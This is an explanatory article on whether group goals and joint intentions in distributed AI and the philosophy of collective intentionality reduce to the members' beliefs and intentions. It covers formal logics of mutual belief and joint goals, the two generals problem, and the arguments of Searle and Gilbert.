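# Group goals in distributed AI and whether they reduce to the members' mental states

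## What it means for a group of agents to want something

Distributed artificial intelligence is the branch of AI that studies several programs or robots acting in the same environment and affecting one another. Each of them is an agent, meaning that it takes in information, chooses between actions and works toward some end. People who build and use such systems often speak of the whole group as they would of one person, saying that a delivery fleet wants the orders out by noon or that a sensor network believes a truck is heading north. Since about 1990, researchers have disagreed over what, if anything, makes such sentences true. A group goal (or group will) is a state of the world that people say a group wants when they treat the group as one thing. The dispute is over whether group goals reduce to facts about the members, and in particular about their minds, even when no two members share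 an intention.

### From one problem to many agents

In the field's first years, researchers rarely asked what a group of agents wanted, because the group's goal was to solve whatever problem its designer had set. Davis (1980), in *Report on the Workshop on Distributed AI*, an account of the first workshop on the subject, held that June, described systems with a single task and machines that had no reason to refuse one another help. One example is the contract net, a scheme he and Reid Smith presented there. A machine with a task too big for it splits the task and broadcasts the pieces. Idle machines bid for the pieces they can do well, and the first machine awards each piece to the bidder it prefers. Durfee and Rosenschein (1994), in *Distributed Problem Solving and Multi-Agent Systems*, pointed out that the bidders are honest and do other agents' work without receiving payment or needing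 a reason.

Steiner and Müller (1991), in *Pre-Proceedings of the 3rd European Workshop*, described a field that by August 1991 had begun to allow agents with unrelated goals. Some researchers still defended the older assumption that agents share a common goal. Durfee (1992), in *What Your Computer Really Needs to Know, You Learned in Kindergarten*, reported that some researchers thought a built-in common goal was contrived, since an autonomous agent ought to arrive at cooperation from its own interests. Others replied that the agents are artificial anyway, so an engineer may build them with common goals.

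It is also hard to say when agents have a common goal. Durfee and Rosenschein's example is PERSUADER, a program by Katia Sycara in which agents represent the two sides of a labor negotiation. Both want a contract, but they rank the possible contracts very differently, so they share a goal only if it is described broadly. Watching the agents doesn't help much either, because agents with a common goal can still distract each other and work at cross purposes. Durfee and Rosenschein concluded that an observer would have to look inside the agents or at the design process.

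### Belief, goal and intention

*Formal Methods in DAI*, a textbook chapter by Singh, Rao and Georgeff, gives the usual vocabulary for describing an agent's internal state. A belief is what the agent takes to be true. Desires are states it would like, and they may conflict; its goals are the desires it has selected because they are consistent and achievable. An intention adds commitment, so the agent keeps it, at least for a while, as circumstances change. An agent's beliefs, desires and intentions can differ. For example, someone may desire to win the lottery and intend to buy a ticket without believing that he will win. Designers like these terms because they describe an agent's state regardless of how it is implemented, and the terms don't require the agent to be conscious.

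Logicians make belief precise by way of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Take a robot that has not checked whether the lift works. It considers two worlds possible, one with a working lift and one with a broken lift, and in both of them the parcel is on the third shelf. The robot therefore believes that the parcel is on the third shelf, and has no belief either way about the lift. In general:

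BEL(i, p), which means that agent i believes p, is true at a world w if and only if p is true at every world that i considers possible at w.

Similarly, GOAL(i, p) is true when p is true in every world in which agent i has what it wants.

Castillo Hern explains in *On distributed artificial intelligence* that an agent in the possible-worlds model believes every tautology and every logical consequence of its beliefs, a defect called logical omniscience. The main alternative, storing beliefs as a list of sentences, has the opposite problem, since an agent may then believe "p and q" without believing "q and p". For goals, the possible-worlds model has the awkward result that an agent wants everything that follows from what it wants, which also affects what a group wants.

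### The uniform and pooled readings

Suppose two robots, a loader and a driver, deliver a parcel. The loader wants the parcel loaded into the van. The driver wants it driven to the customer and has no information about loading. What do they want as a pair?

On the uniform reading, a group wants p when every member wants p:

EGOAL(G, p) = GOAL(1, p) ∧ GOAL(2, p) ∧ … ∧ GOAL(n, p)

The notation comes from "Social Plans", by Anand Rao, Michael Georgeff and Elizabeth Sonenberg, in the volume edited by Steiner and Müller. They allow a member to be a group itself, in which case every individual in that smaller group must also want p. On the uniform reading, the two robots have almost no goals as a pair. The pair wants neither the parcel loaded nor the parcel driven, because only the loader has the first goal and only the driver has the second. In the possible-worlds model, each robot also wants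 whatever follows from its goal, so both robots, and therefore the pair, want the parcel "loaded or driven", which is too weak a goal to ensure that the parcel is delivered.

The result is also rather fragile. Suppose the driver learns that nobody can drive a parcel that is not in the van. If every world in which the driver has what it wants now obeys that rule, the parcel is loaded in all of them, so in the model the driver wants it loaded. The two robots now have a common goal, although the driver is trying to do exactly what it was trying to do before. Agent theorists know of this problem, and Singh, Rao and Georgeff list as an important constraint on intentions that an agent should not automatically intend whatever it believes will follow from what it intends.

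On the pooled reading, a group wants the conjunction of its members' goals. If one robot wants the parcel loaded and the other wants it driven, the pair wants it loaded and driven, which is much closer to what a customer would mean, even though neither robot wants both. A group wants uniformly whatever is true in every world that would satisfy at least one member, and it wants on the pooled reading whatever is true in every world that would satisfy all of them together. Adding a member can therefore remove goals from the group on the uniform reading and add goals on the pooled reading, but not the reverse.

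Pooling gives absurd results when members' goals conflict. If a third robot wants the parcel to stay on the shelf, no world satisfies all three members. Any statement is true in every member of an empty set, so the model implies that the group wants everything. Pooling also assigns shared goals to agents that aren't a group. A loader in Hamburg and a robot vacuum cleaner in Lima have the pooled goal that the parcel be loaded and the carpet clean, but nobody would call them a group on that account. Pooling can also miss how the parts of a goal fit together. *Group Intentions* (Singh 1990) describes a team that intends to build the walls of a house and then the roof, although the crew that builds the walls may leave for its next job and not care about the roof. On the uniform reading, this team has no goal about the roof. On the pooled reading, it has the goal of building both, but the order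 is part of that goal only if some member wants that order.

### What a group believes and knows

Belief and knowledge divide in a similar way, and their definitions are older and better settled. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) studied networks of processors, each with its own memory. They required that whatever an agent knows be true, which is what usually distinguishes knowledge from belief. Everyone in a group knows p when each member knows p, as in the uniform reading. A group has distributed knowledge of p, the counterpart of the pooled reading, when someone who knew everything the members know would know p.

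Two agents can have distributed knowledge of a fact that neither of them knows. For example, a door has a one-digit code. Agent A knows that the code is 4 or 7, and agent B knows only that it is not 4. A cannot tell which of the two digits is right, and B still has nine possibilities, but combining what they know rules out every digit except 7.

A and B can now exchange messages, but a message may get lost. B sends A the message "not 4", and A works out that the code is 7, so someone in the group now knows it. A writes back "it is 7", and when the message arrives, everyone knows. But A cannot tell whether its message arrived, so A does not know that B knows. An acknowledgement from B would settle that if it arrived, but B would not know whether it had. Each message that arrives adds one level of knowledge about what the other knows, but no finite number of messages can supply every level.

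Mutual belief is the state with no layer missing: everyone believes p, everyone believes that everyone believes p, and so on without end. Rao, Georgeff and Sonenberg fold the endless list into a definition that refers to itself:

MBEL(G, p) = EBEL(G, p) ∧ EBEL(G, MBEL(G, p))

Here EBEL means that everyone in the group believes. The corresponding state for knowledge is common knowledge, which Halpern and Moses proved agents cannot attain by communicating when message delivery is not guaranteed. Common knowledge is the strongest state in their ordering, followed by the finite layers of everyone knowing that everyone knows, then everyone knowing, someone knowing, and finally distributed knowledge. Whether these states differ depends on how the machines are connected. If all the processors share one memory and know exactly what is in it, the states are equivalent, and any fact that one processor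 knows is common knowledge.

The parallel between knowledge and goals is imperfect because the members' goals, like their beliefs, may conflict when pooled. Their knowledge never conflicts, since everything they know is true in the actual world.

Distributed knowledge matters to the dispute because computer scientists ascribe it to a group without supposing that any member knows the fact in question. Halpern and Moses give the example of deadlock, in which several processes wait for each other and none can proceed. The system has distributed knowledge of the deadlock before any processor has detected it, and a detection algorithm turns this into knowledge that some processor has. Similarly, no individual member has a pooled goal, and this is no more mysterious. Formal joint goals, such as the one that Levesque, Cohen and Nunes defined in *On Acting Together* (1990), require much more, because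 the members must also have beliefs about each other's goals.

### Three things "reduces" can mean

A reduction explains a group's attitude wholly in terms of facts about its members. People who say that group goals reduce may be making any of three claims, some of which could be true even if others are false.

In one sense of "reducible", used by Stoutland (2008), a social agent's intentions and beliefs can be defined in terms of its members' intentions, beliefs, actions and reasons. He distinguishes this from the eliminativist view that there are no social agents. Because his list includes actions, a group's intentions could be reducible in this sense without being definable from the members' mental states alone. The uniform and pooled readings are stricter because they define the group's goal only in terms of the members' goals.

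Supervenience is a weaker claim. It requires that the group cannot differ unless its members differ in some way, but not that anyone can write down a definition. Consider three robots that vote on a route. Two want the north road and one wants the south road, and a separate program counts the votes. If the program uses majority rule, the group's goal is the north road. If it requires unanimity, the group has no goal about the route. The robots' goals are the same in both cases, and so are their other mental states if none of them has any belief about the counting rule. So if the result of the count is the group's goal, that goal does not supervene on the members' minds alone. It may still supervene on their minds together with the counting rule, which is not a mental fact.

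The explanatory claim is that facts about the members account for why the group has the goal and for what happens as a result. This claim can fail even when a definition succeeds, as the loader and the driver show. Their pooled goal can be defined from two mental facts, one about each robot. But part of the reason the parcel reaches the customer may be that the van cannot start until its rear door is shut, and part may be that an engineer who wanted parcels delivered gave the robots these two goals rather than some other pair. Neither is a fact about what the robots want or believe. Conversely, one can explain a particular delivery, step by step, from the states of the two robots without a general definition of what it is for a group to want something.

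Even if the robots share no intention, anyone who accepts the pooled reading can define the group's goal from their minds, but the Hamburg loader and the Lima vacuum cleaner are a reason not to accept that reading as it stands. The rival positions are largely proposals about what distinguishes a group with a goal from a collection of agents with goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* covers most of the philosophical ones. Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller, and in a different way Michael Bratman, build a joint intention (an intention to act together that the members hold and know they hold) out of ordinary individual intentions and the members' attitudes to one another. John Searle holds that each participant has a special kind of intention, with "we" as its subject, which is in an individual mind but is not made up of ordinary intentions. Margaret Gilbert requires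 all the participants to openly express their readiness to commit themselves jointly. Others attribute the intention to the group itself. Within distributed AI, Singh derives a group's intentions from its members' strategies and its internal organization, without requiring mutual belief. Cristiano Castelfranchi, Maria Miceli and Amedeo Cesta start from objective dependence, in which one agent needs another's action to reach its goal, whether or not either of them knows it.

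## Group goals built from members' goals and mutual beliefs (1984–1991)

A thousand strangers who all want it to rain tomorrow during a drought aren't doing anything together, and if half of them stopped wanting rain, the other half would have no cause for complaint. On the uniform reading, they still want rain as a group, because each of them wants it. Learning of one another's wishes wouldn't do much to make this a joint goal. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, two people each intend to visit the Taj Mahal tomorrow. Each can know what the other intends, and this can be open between them, without their intending to go there together.

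If a group's goals are simply its members' goals pooled together, they can conflict, and the conflict isn't always obvious. For example, two robots may each want to be on a charging dock at noon when the dock holds only one. Theorists rule out such conflicts within a single agent by assumption. In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes assume that an agent's goals are consistent with one another and with its beliefs. This assumption is much harder to defend for goals that members chose separately.

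The main revised accounts from this period still gave each member some goal or intention but added beliefs about the other members, and they all relied on mutual belief. Halpern and Moses had worked out the corresponding state of knowledge, called common knowledge, for computer networks in the first version of their paper in 1984.

### We-intentions

The philosophers Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller proposed one such repair. Tuomela and Miller (1988), in *We-intentions*, analyzed what it is for a single person to intend something as one of "us". Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, restate the core of the analysis for two people. Let A be a joint action that consists of A1, which P1 does, and A2, which P2 does. P1 has a we-intention to do A if:

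1. P1 intends to do A1;
2. P1 believes that P2 will do A2;
3. P1 believes that P2 believes that P1 will do A1, and so on.

The loader and the driver from the parcel example have no we-intention at first, because neither has any beliefs about the other. The loader has a we-intention to deliver the parcel if it comes to believe that the driver will drive, that the driver expects the parcel to be loaded, and so on through further levels of beliefs about each other's beliefs. Gold and Sugden point out that these conditions consist only of individual intentions and a network of beliefs, so the account reduces we-intentions to mental facts about the members.

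They object that too many cases satisfy it. Suppose two people want the same resource. Each can play "dove" (offer to share, but back down if the other wants everything) or "hawk" (demand everything and be ready to fight). Two doves get 2 each, and two hawks get −5 each. If a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 3 and the dove gets nothing. Suppose also that it is common knowledge that people in P1's position almost always play hawk and people in P2's position almost always play dove. P1 expects a dove and so intends to play hawk, P2 expects a hawk and so intends to play dove, and each knows what the other expects. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each person's choice is the best reply to the other's. It also satisfies all the conditions above, although P1 is just taking the resource and P2 is backing down.

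Tuomela and Miller also require that A be a "joint social action" and that P1 do A1 in order for the participants to succeed in doing A. Gold and Sugden accept that these conditions may exclude some cases, such as two people who overfish a lake because each does better by overfishing whatever the other does. They don't see how the conditions exclude the hawk and the dove, and it is hard to be sure that they do, since P1 wants P2 to play dove and P2 wants to avoid a fight. The safest way to exclude the case is to say that the two aren't cooperating, but cooperation is what the analysis was supposed to explain. Gold and Sugden suggest looking instead at how the members reached their intentions, especially whether each asked "What should we do?" or "What should I do?"

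### Shared plans

Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner came to the problem from the study of conversation. Programs that interpreted language usually treated the speaker as having a plan and the hearer as inferring it and helping with it. In *Plans for Discourse*, a 1988 report that became a book chapter in 1990, Grosz and Sidner objected that two people often make a plan together. They describe two children, one with blue blocks and one with green, who decide to build a tower from both. If the children had only private plans, the first would have to be planning a tower of blue blocks with gaps in just the right places, and the second a tower of green blocks with gaps to match, which is not a believable description of what either has in mind.

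Their definition extends Martha Pollack's account of an individual's plan, in which having a plan means having certain beliefs and intentions. In the extended version, two agents have a shared plan to do A when:

1. they mutually believe that each of them can do the actions that fall to that agent;
2. they mutually believe that these actions stand in the right relation to A, for instance that doing them amounts to doing A;
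3. they mutually believe that each intends to do those actions;
4. they mutually believe that each intends to do them as a way of doing A;
5. each does intend to do those actions;
6. each does intend to do them as a way of doing A.

Neither child has to intend the other child's actions. *Collaborative Plans for Group Activities*, a later revision of the theory, describes the purpose of the original version as letting two agents coordinate without any jointly held intention. So the 1990 theory explains a group's plan by individual intentions and mutual beliefs alone. However, the sixth clause requires each child to have the tower in mind, so a child who puts blue blocks wherever someone points, with no idea what they are for, has no shared plan. The original version covered only activities that split directly into actions by single agents, so it could not handle building a house whose roof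 is itself a job for three people.

The definition requires a lot of mutual belief, but less than it may seem to. Lochbaum, Grosz and Sidner (1990), in *Models of Plans to Support Communication*, replaced the second clause with mutual belief in a recipe, meaning a set of actions and the relations between them at one level of detail. In their example, two people who manage a computer network agree to divert traffic from an overloaded switch and then replace the switch. They need mutual beliefs about these two actions, but not about which settings the person diverting the traffic will change.

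The agents also don't have to say all of it aloud. Grosz and Sidner propose default rules, which agents follow unless they have evidence against them. If one cooperative agent tells another that she wants something, both may assume that she would like a shared plan for getting it, unless she can plainly get it alone. The other agent still has to agree, but may do so tacitly. Once both know they are building a shared plan, each can fill in the unspoken beliefs the plan needs and assume that the other is doing the same.

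### Joint persistent goals

A convoy of two cars can break up even if both drivers meet conditions like these. In *On Acting Together*, A leads and B follows until B knows his way home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and they mutually believe this. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes take these conditions to be essentially the ones that Tuomela and Miller, and Grosz and Sidner, proposed. But A might realize that he doesn't know where B lives. A rational agent gives up a goal he thinks is impossible, so A would stop leading, and nothing in the arrangement would keep him from speeding away. Or B might recognize a street, consider the goal achieved, and pull over.

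Even if neither of these things happens, the drivers know that they could. If A makes an odd turn, B may conclude that A is lost and make other plans. If B stops because of engine trouble, A may conclude that B knows the way and drive on. B may foresee this and be afraid to stop.

The remedy starts from commitment in a single agent. Agent x has a persistent goal p, relative to a reason q, when x believes that p is false, wants p to become true, and goes on wanting it until x believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q no longer holds. Henry Kautz pointed out that this definition can't be extended to a pair just by treating the pair as one agent and replacing belief with mutual belief. If A alone comes to believe that the goal is impossible, he must drop it, so the two no longer have a mutual goal. But the extended definition requires the mutual goal to last until they mutually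 believe it is impossible, which they don't yet. It follows that they never had a joint goal in the first place. An individual doesn't have this problem because, in the theory, an agent that believes its goal is impossible also knows that it believes so.

Levesque and colleagues therefore define a weak goal, which x has toward partner y in any one of three situations:

- x does not believe that p is true yet, and wants it to become true;
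- x believes that p is true, and wants x and y to believe this mutually;
- x believes that p will never be true, and wants x and y to believe this mutually.

Two agents have a joint persistent goal p, relative to q, when they mutually believe that p is false and that they both want it to become true. They must also keep mutually believing that each has at least the weak goal until they mutually believe that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q no longer holds.

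It follows that each partner has p as a persistent goal of his own. It also follows that if one of them privately discovers that p is achieved or impossible, the joint goal is over, but he now has a persistent goal of making this mutually believed. So when B recognizes his street, he has to signal to A and not just pull over. Levesque and colleagues use this to explain why contracts usually have concrete deliverables, since a party has to be able to show the other that the work is done.

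The 1990 definition treats irrelevance slightly differently from success and impossibility. A member must tell the partner if the goal has been achieved or is impossible, but the reason q only gives the pair another way to end the commitment together. A reader's response, published by MIT OpenCourseWare, to Cohen and Levesque's *Teamwork* (1991) lists the goal's irrelevance alongside success and impossibility as things that members must be able to communicate.

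*On Acting Together* argues that it can be rational to keep driving for the sake of a partner who may already have given up, because the partner is committed to saying so, which limits the wasted effort, and because the project would collapse if everyone quit at the first suspicion. Under this theory, however, suspicion can rule out a joint commitment. If two governments sign a treaty and one merely believes that the other doubts that it shares the treaty's goals, they don't mutually believe that they share those goals, so they have no joint commitment.

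Levesque and colleagues allow that a convoy seems to have beliefs and goals of its own, but hold that these "ultimately reduce" to the mental states of the participants. Their definition of a joint persistent goal supports this, since it contains only beliefs, goals and how long they last. Because duration is part of the definition, whether a group has such a goal depends on its members' future mental states as well as their present ones. Two pairs of drivers could have the same beliefs and goals this morning, yet only one pair would be jointly committed if a driver in the other pair will forget the arrangement at noon.

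### Social agents

Unlike the three proposals so far, which cover only the people or programs that act together, the logic in *Social Plans* (Rao, Georgeff and Sonenberg, 1991) treats the group itself as an agent. This "social agent" is an abstract entity that stands for several agents, and its members may be individuals or other social agents. Their example is a table so long that it takes three teams of two to lift it, one team at each end and one in the middle. The model includes a relation that lists who belongs to which social agent, and this list is given rather than determined by what the members think.

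A social agent can have a plan without intending to carry it out, because a plan in this sense is more like a recipe. Its precondition describes when the plan is usable, and its body specifies who does what and in what order. The logic also allows members to carry out the body without jointly intending to, so an observer who sees a group complete every step can't conclude that it had a joint intention. Steps can fail as well as succeed, and a failure may rule out another try, as when someone loses their grip on a glass table.

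The attitudes of a social agent begin with what all its members believe:

EBEL(G, p) = BEL(i, p) for every individual member i ∧ EBEL(H, p) for every member H that is itself a social agent

"Everyone wants" (EGOAL) and "everyone intends" (EINTEND) work the same way. The definitions break teams down into individuals, so how the members are grouped doesn't affect what everyone believes, wants or intends. If six lifters form three teams of two, everyone in the group believes p under the same conditions as if they formed one team of six. The grouping does matter for plans, which assign actions to particular teams.

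With mutual belief (MBEL) defined as before, Rao and colleagues add two definitions:

JGOAL(G, p) = EGOAL(G, p) ∧ MBEL(G, JGOAL(G, p))

JINTEND(G, p) = EINTEND(G, p) ∧ MBEL(G, JINTEND(G, p))

A group has the joint goal p when every member wants p and the members mutually believe that p is their joint goal. Joint intention has the same form, with "intends" in place of "wants".

Their main theorem connects these attitudes, and it depends on an assumption about individuals. Each possible world in the model is a tree, with a single past and a future that branches wherever the agent has a choice. The worlds that represent an agent's goals come from the worlds it believes possible by cutting off branches, and cutting off more branches gives the worlds that represent its intentions. Anything that happens on some branch of a cut-down tree also happens on some branch of the full one. So if an agent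 intends that something be possible, it has this as a goal, and if it has this as a goal, it believes that the thing is possible:

INTEND(i, p) → GOAL(i, p) → BEL(i, p)

This is called strong realism. It holds for claims that something is possible, but not for claims that it is inevitable. If a robot intends to deliver a parcel, the worlds of its intentions may leave out every branch on which the parcel stays where it is. Delivery is then inevitable in those worlds, but the robot needn't believe that it is inevitable.

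The theorem is that the same chain holds for groups:

JINTEND(G, p) → JGOAL(G, p) → MBEL(G, p)

If every member intends p, then by strong realism every member wants p. The members mutually believe that they all intend p, and in this kind of logic agents believe whatever follows from their beliefs, so they also mutually believe that they all want p. Together, these make p a joint goal. The same argument, applied to the step from wanting to believing, shows that a group that jointly intends a delivery mutually believes that the delivery is possible. Rao and colleagues stress that they did not have to assume this about groups but derived it from the definitions and a fact about individuals, as one would hope to do if group attitudes reduce to individual ones.

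They unfold the definitions for a group of two, a and b, who jointly intend that a do e and that b then do f. Let s stand for the whole sequence. From the joint intention come six facts about the two agents separately:

INTEND(a, s), GOAL(a, s), BEL(a, s)

INTEND(b, s), GOAL(b, s), BEL(b, s)

and six about what each believes of the other:

BEL(a, INTEND(b, s)), BEL(a, GOAL(b, s)), BEL(a, BEL(b, s))

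BEL(b, INTEND(a, s)), BEL(b, GOAL(a, s)), BEL(b, BEL(a, s))

The next level includes BEL(a, BEL(b, INTEND(a, s))), which means that a believes that b believes that a intends s, and the levels continue to any depth.

In the logic of social agents, each member intends what all of them will do. If one agent loads a parcel and another drives it to the customer, the loader has to intend the drive as well as the loading. If each has a goal only about its own half of the job, they have no joint goal of delivering the parcel, however reliably it arrives. The logic differs most from shared plans on this point. Grosz and Sidner mention strong philosophical arguments that a person can intend only his own actions, and they designed their definition of shared plans accordingly.

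The definition is weak in other respects. It doesn't require any member to want the others to keep the goal. In *Collective Intentions*, Dunin-Kęplicz and Verbrugge (2002) chose a stronger definition, in which every member also intends that all the others share the intention. If agent a privately gives up, the joint goal ends at that moment, and a has no duty to tell agent b. *Social Plans* contains a formula for an agent that foresees another's failure and sets out to convince it that its efforts are futile, but this is an optional example of helpfulness and doesn't follow from having a joint goal.

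The paper ends with a rule for planning by groups. If a social agent has a plan for p, has p as a joint goal, and mutually believes the plan's precondition, then it jointly intends to carry out the plan's body. The rule describes the result of deliberation, and the paper leaves for later work how several agents would deliberate and negotiate to reach it.

### Whether a definition that mentions itself reduces anything

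The definition of "joint goal" uses the term itself. If we must know what a joint goal is to understand what the members believe, the definition does not seem to reduce joint goals to the members' mental states.

Mutual belief is also circular, but harmlessly so. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Common Ground* gives the example of Ken and Maggy, who agree to meet at the British Museum at noon. Let x be the statement that each of them believes (a) that they both expect to meet there at noon and (b) that x is true. One can unfold x indefinitely, and each step yields an ordinary belief about the other person. Halpern and Moses think that people do arrive at common knowledge in this way. When a father tells a group of children that at least one of them has mud on her forehead, the children enter a single state in which each of them knows the fact and knows that they are all in that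 state, rather than learning infinitely many facts one by one.

Mutual belief can also be given a non-circular definition that refers only to what individual members consider possible. Dunin-Kęplicz and Verbrugge use steps between possible worlds, where each step leads from one world to another that some member considers possible there. A group mutually believes p if p is true in every world reachable from the current world by one or more steps.

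The definition of a joint goal needs a little more work, because it is an equation, and an equation can have several solutions. Halpern and Moses note this about common knowledge. A statement that is always false solves their equation, and so does common knowledge of the fact in question together with any other fact. They choose the most inclusive solution, the one that every other solution implies. The same choice for joint goals gives a simple result. A joint goal implies that everyone wants p, and also that they mutually believe that everyone wants p. Conversely, if both of these things are true, then the members mutually believe both of them, since mutual belief includes mutual belief in itself. So the most inclusive solution is:

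JGOAL(G, p) = EGOAL(G, p) ∧ MBEL(G, EGOAL(G, p))

This solution removes the circularity. Apart from the list of members, the definition now refers only to what the members want and believe, so on this account a joint goal does reduce to the members' mental states.

The people in the drought also satisfy this condition. Suppose all thousand listen to the same broadcast, which reports that every listener wants rain, and they mutually believe the report. They now have rain as a joint goal, though they are no more of a group than before. Rao and colleagues can avoid this by choosing a narrower solution to the equation. If agents are never wrong about their own beliefs, another solution is that everyone wants p and they mutually believe both this and that they have agreed to pursue p together. Rao and colleagues seem to have something like this in mind when they reply to an example about business-school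 graduates by suggesting that the graduates could have met and adopted a joint goal. But the equation doesn't require an agreement. Anyone who adds one has to explain what an agreement is, and if it is the adoption of a joint goal, the definition is circular again.

### Two generals

All of these accounts need mutual belief, but according to an old argument, agents who communicate over an unreliable channel can't get it. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no plan yet and can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends "Let's attack at dawn", and the message arrives. But A can't tell that it has, and as with the messages about the door code, each acknowledgement leaves its sender unsure whether it arrived.

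Halpern and Moses prove that no number of messages can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some procedure could, and take the smallest number of delivered messages after which the generals attack. It can't be zero, because then B would never have heard of the plan. Whoever sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the procedure guarantees that neither attacks alone, the other general must attack even if that message is lost. The generals would then attack after fewer delivered messages, which contradicts the choice of the smallest number. So generals who insist on a guarantee never attack, even when every message gets through. Even if they don't have to attack at the same time, no procedure can guarantee that if one attacks, the other eventually will.

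The generals' failure is one case of the theorem that agents can't attain common knowledge through messages that may get lost. The same holds if every message arrives but there is no limit on how long it takes. Even a tight limit may not be enough. Suppose that messages from one robot to another arrive either at once or after exactly one second, and that both robots know this. The sender has to wait one second to be sure that the receiver has the message. The receiver can't tell whether the message was delayed, so it has to wait a second after receiving it to be sure that the sender is sure. The sender can be sure of that only two seconds after sending the message. Each further round adds another second, and common knowledge requires infinitely many rounds, so the robots never attain it.

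The difficulty comes from uncertainty about how long messages take to arrive. If every message took exactly one second, a single message would produce common knowledge after one second. A shared clock also solves the problem if the message states when it was sent. Without such a clock, real machines never start or receive messages at perfectly predictable moments. Halpern and Moses therefore conclude that practical systems can't strictly attain common knowledge of anything new, and the same reasoning applies to people.

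These theorems are about knowledge, which has to be true, but agents can still have mutual belief if they are willing to risk being wrong. Suppose each general assumes that messengers always get through, and that the other general assumes this too. One message then produces mutual belief that they will attack at dawn. If the enemy captures the messenger, general A still holds these beliefs, now falsely, and attacks alone. In the same way, a member of a group can act on a joint goal that doesn't exist.

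Designers deal with this in different ways. *On Acting Together* assumes that the partners can always reach the mutual belief they need. Dunin-Kęplicz and Verbrugge acknowledge that collective belief is hard to attain when the agents don't all know that they can trust the channel, but they keep it as an abstraction for studying teamwork. One example in *Social Plans* is a weaker rule under which two agents may adopt a joint goal once each has verified that the other has the goal. This rule requires only one level of belief about the other agent, which any real program could check.

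Halpern and Moses look for weaker states of knowledge that are still useful. If a broadcast reaches every machine within a few milliseconds of the first, then each machine knows that all of them will know within that interval, and that all of them will know this too. That is enough for actions that need only be nearly simultaneous. If messages arrive with known probabilities, the generals can arrange that when one attacks, the other very probably will. Sometimes it's safe enough to treat a fact as common knowledge slightly too early. The sites of a distributed database, for example, record a transaction at slightly different moments, so their records briefly disagree, but they agree again once the last site has recorded it.

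Lost messages are a particular problem for joint persistent goals, because a partner who privately discovers that the goal is achieved or impossible must keep trying to make this known until there is mutual belief. If B's signals to A might get lost, B could go on forever trying to establish that he knows his way home. In a footnote, Levesque and colleagues suggest letting the reason q expire on a certain date. This works even when no messages get through, as long as the agents share a clock. Halpern and Moses observe that when everyone can see the same clock, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock.

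## Arguments that joint intentions do not reduce (from 1989)

According to two philosophers, the members of a group could lack a joint intention even if every message arrived, they all wanted the same thing, and they mutually believed that they did. Margaret Gilbert has argued since her 1989 book *On Social Facts* that the members must also commit themselves jointly. In *Collective Intentions and Actions* (1990), John Searle argued that each member must have a special kind of intention that does not reduce to any combination of ordinary intentions and beliefs.

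### The business-school graduates

Searle imagines people sitting around a park who each run to the shelter in the middle when it begins to rain. On another day, the same people are dancers whose choreography has them run to the same shelter with exactly the same movements. Only the dancers are doing something together. Since nothing else differs, Ludwig (2007), in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, agrees with Searle that the difference must lie in their intentions or other attitudes.

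This pair of cases is no threat to Tuomela and Miller, or to Grosz and Sidner, because the picnickers needn't have any beliefs about one another. Searle therefore needed a group that has all the mutual beliefs and still isn't acting together. He described the graduates of a business school:

1. The school teaches Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand, on which people help humanity by pursuing their own selfish interests.
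2. Each graduate believes the theory and intends to help humanity by pursuing his own interests.
3. Each believes that all the other graduates will do the same.
4. They mutually believe all of this.

The second version of the story differs from the first only in that the graduates make a pact to help humanity together by each pursuing his own interests. The two classes may go on to have the same careers, but Searle holds that only the second has a collective intention. The first class has learned that it shouldn't have one, because the invisible hand is supposed to work without anybody's cooperation.

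Tuomela and Miller's core conditions don't separate the two classes. If the joint action is helping humanity and each graduate's share is pursuing his own interests, then each intends his share, expects the others to do theirs, and believes that they expect the same of him. Tuomela and Miller could answer that a graduate must also intend to do his *part* in the joint action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* gives Searle's reply. If a "part" is anything that contributes to the result, the graduates in the first class are doing their parts. If it is a part in something people are doing together, the analysis relies on the notion it was meant to explain.

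The argument depends on the judgment that the first class has no joint intention, which seems right. Suppose a graduate quits his bank to work for a charity. If he was in the first class, he has only stopped believing in the invisible hand, and his classmates have no grounds for complaint. A graduate of the second class who did the same would have broken a pact, even if he now does more good.

### An intention with "we" as its subject

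Searle concludes that each graduate in the second class has a primitive attitude of the form "we intend", but he rules out the class having a mind of its own. Ludwig quotes two constraints that Searle places on any account of such intentions. First, society consists entirely of individuals, and all consciousness is in individual brains. Second, what a person intends can't depend on whether he is right about his surroundings. If I push a stalled car thinking that its driver is pushing too, I can have the intention "we are pushing the car" even if he is only stretching his calves.

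A we-intention also has to make the individual who holds it act. In another of Searle's examples, Jones stirs a hollandaise sauce while Smith pours in the ingredients. Each could intend his own action and expect a sauce to result while merely taking advantage of what the other happens to be doing, so that intention and expectation aren't enough for a we-intention. Searle's solution is an intention with a collective goal and an individual means. Jones intends that they mix the sauce by means of his stirring. Similarly, a football player blocks an opponent as part of his team's pass play.

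Searle's second reason for rejecting reductions that use mutual belief, according to Wilby's *Subject, Mode and Content in "We-Intentions"*, was that they lead to a potentially infinite hierarchy of beliefs. This reason is weaker than the first, since one can define mutual belief without listing each level.

Searle denies that "we intend" can be analyzed into "I intend" plus beliefs, but he insists that a group's intention can consist only of facts about individual minds. If matching we-intentions in all the members were enough for a group to have an intention, his theory would be a reduction in the sense used here, with we-intentions added to the list of mental facts.

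However, matching we-intentions don't seem to be enough. Ludwig imagines three inmates of widely separated institutions for the criminally insane. Each dreams that an angel has assigned them to blow up the Golden Gate Bridge with partners who must remain unknown. All three escape and plant explosives on different parts of the bridge, and by coincidence they set them off at about the same time. They have blown up the bridge together, but they haven't done so together intentionally.

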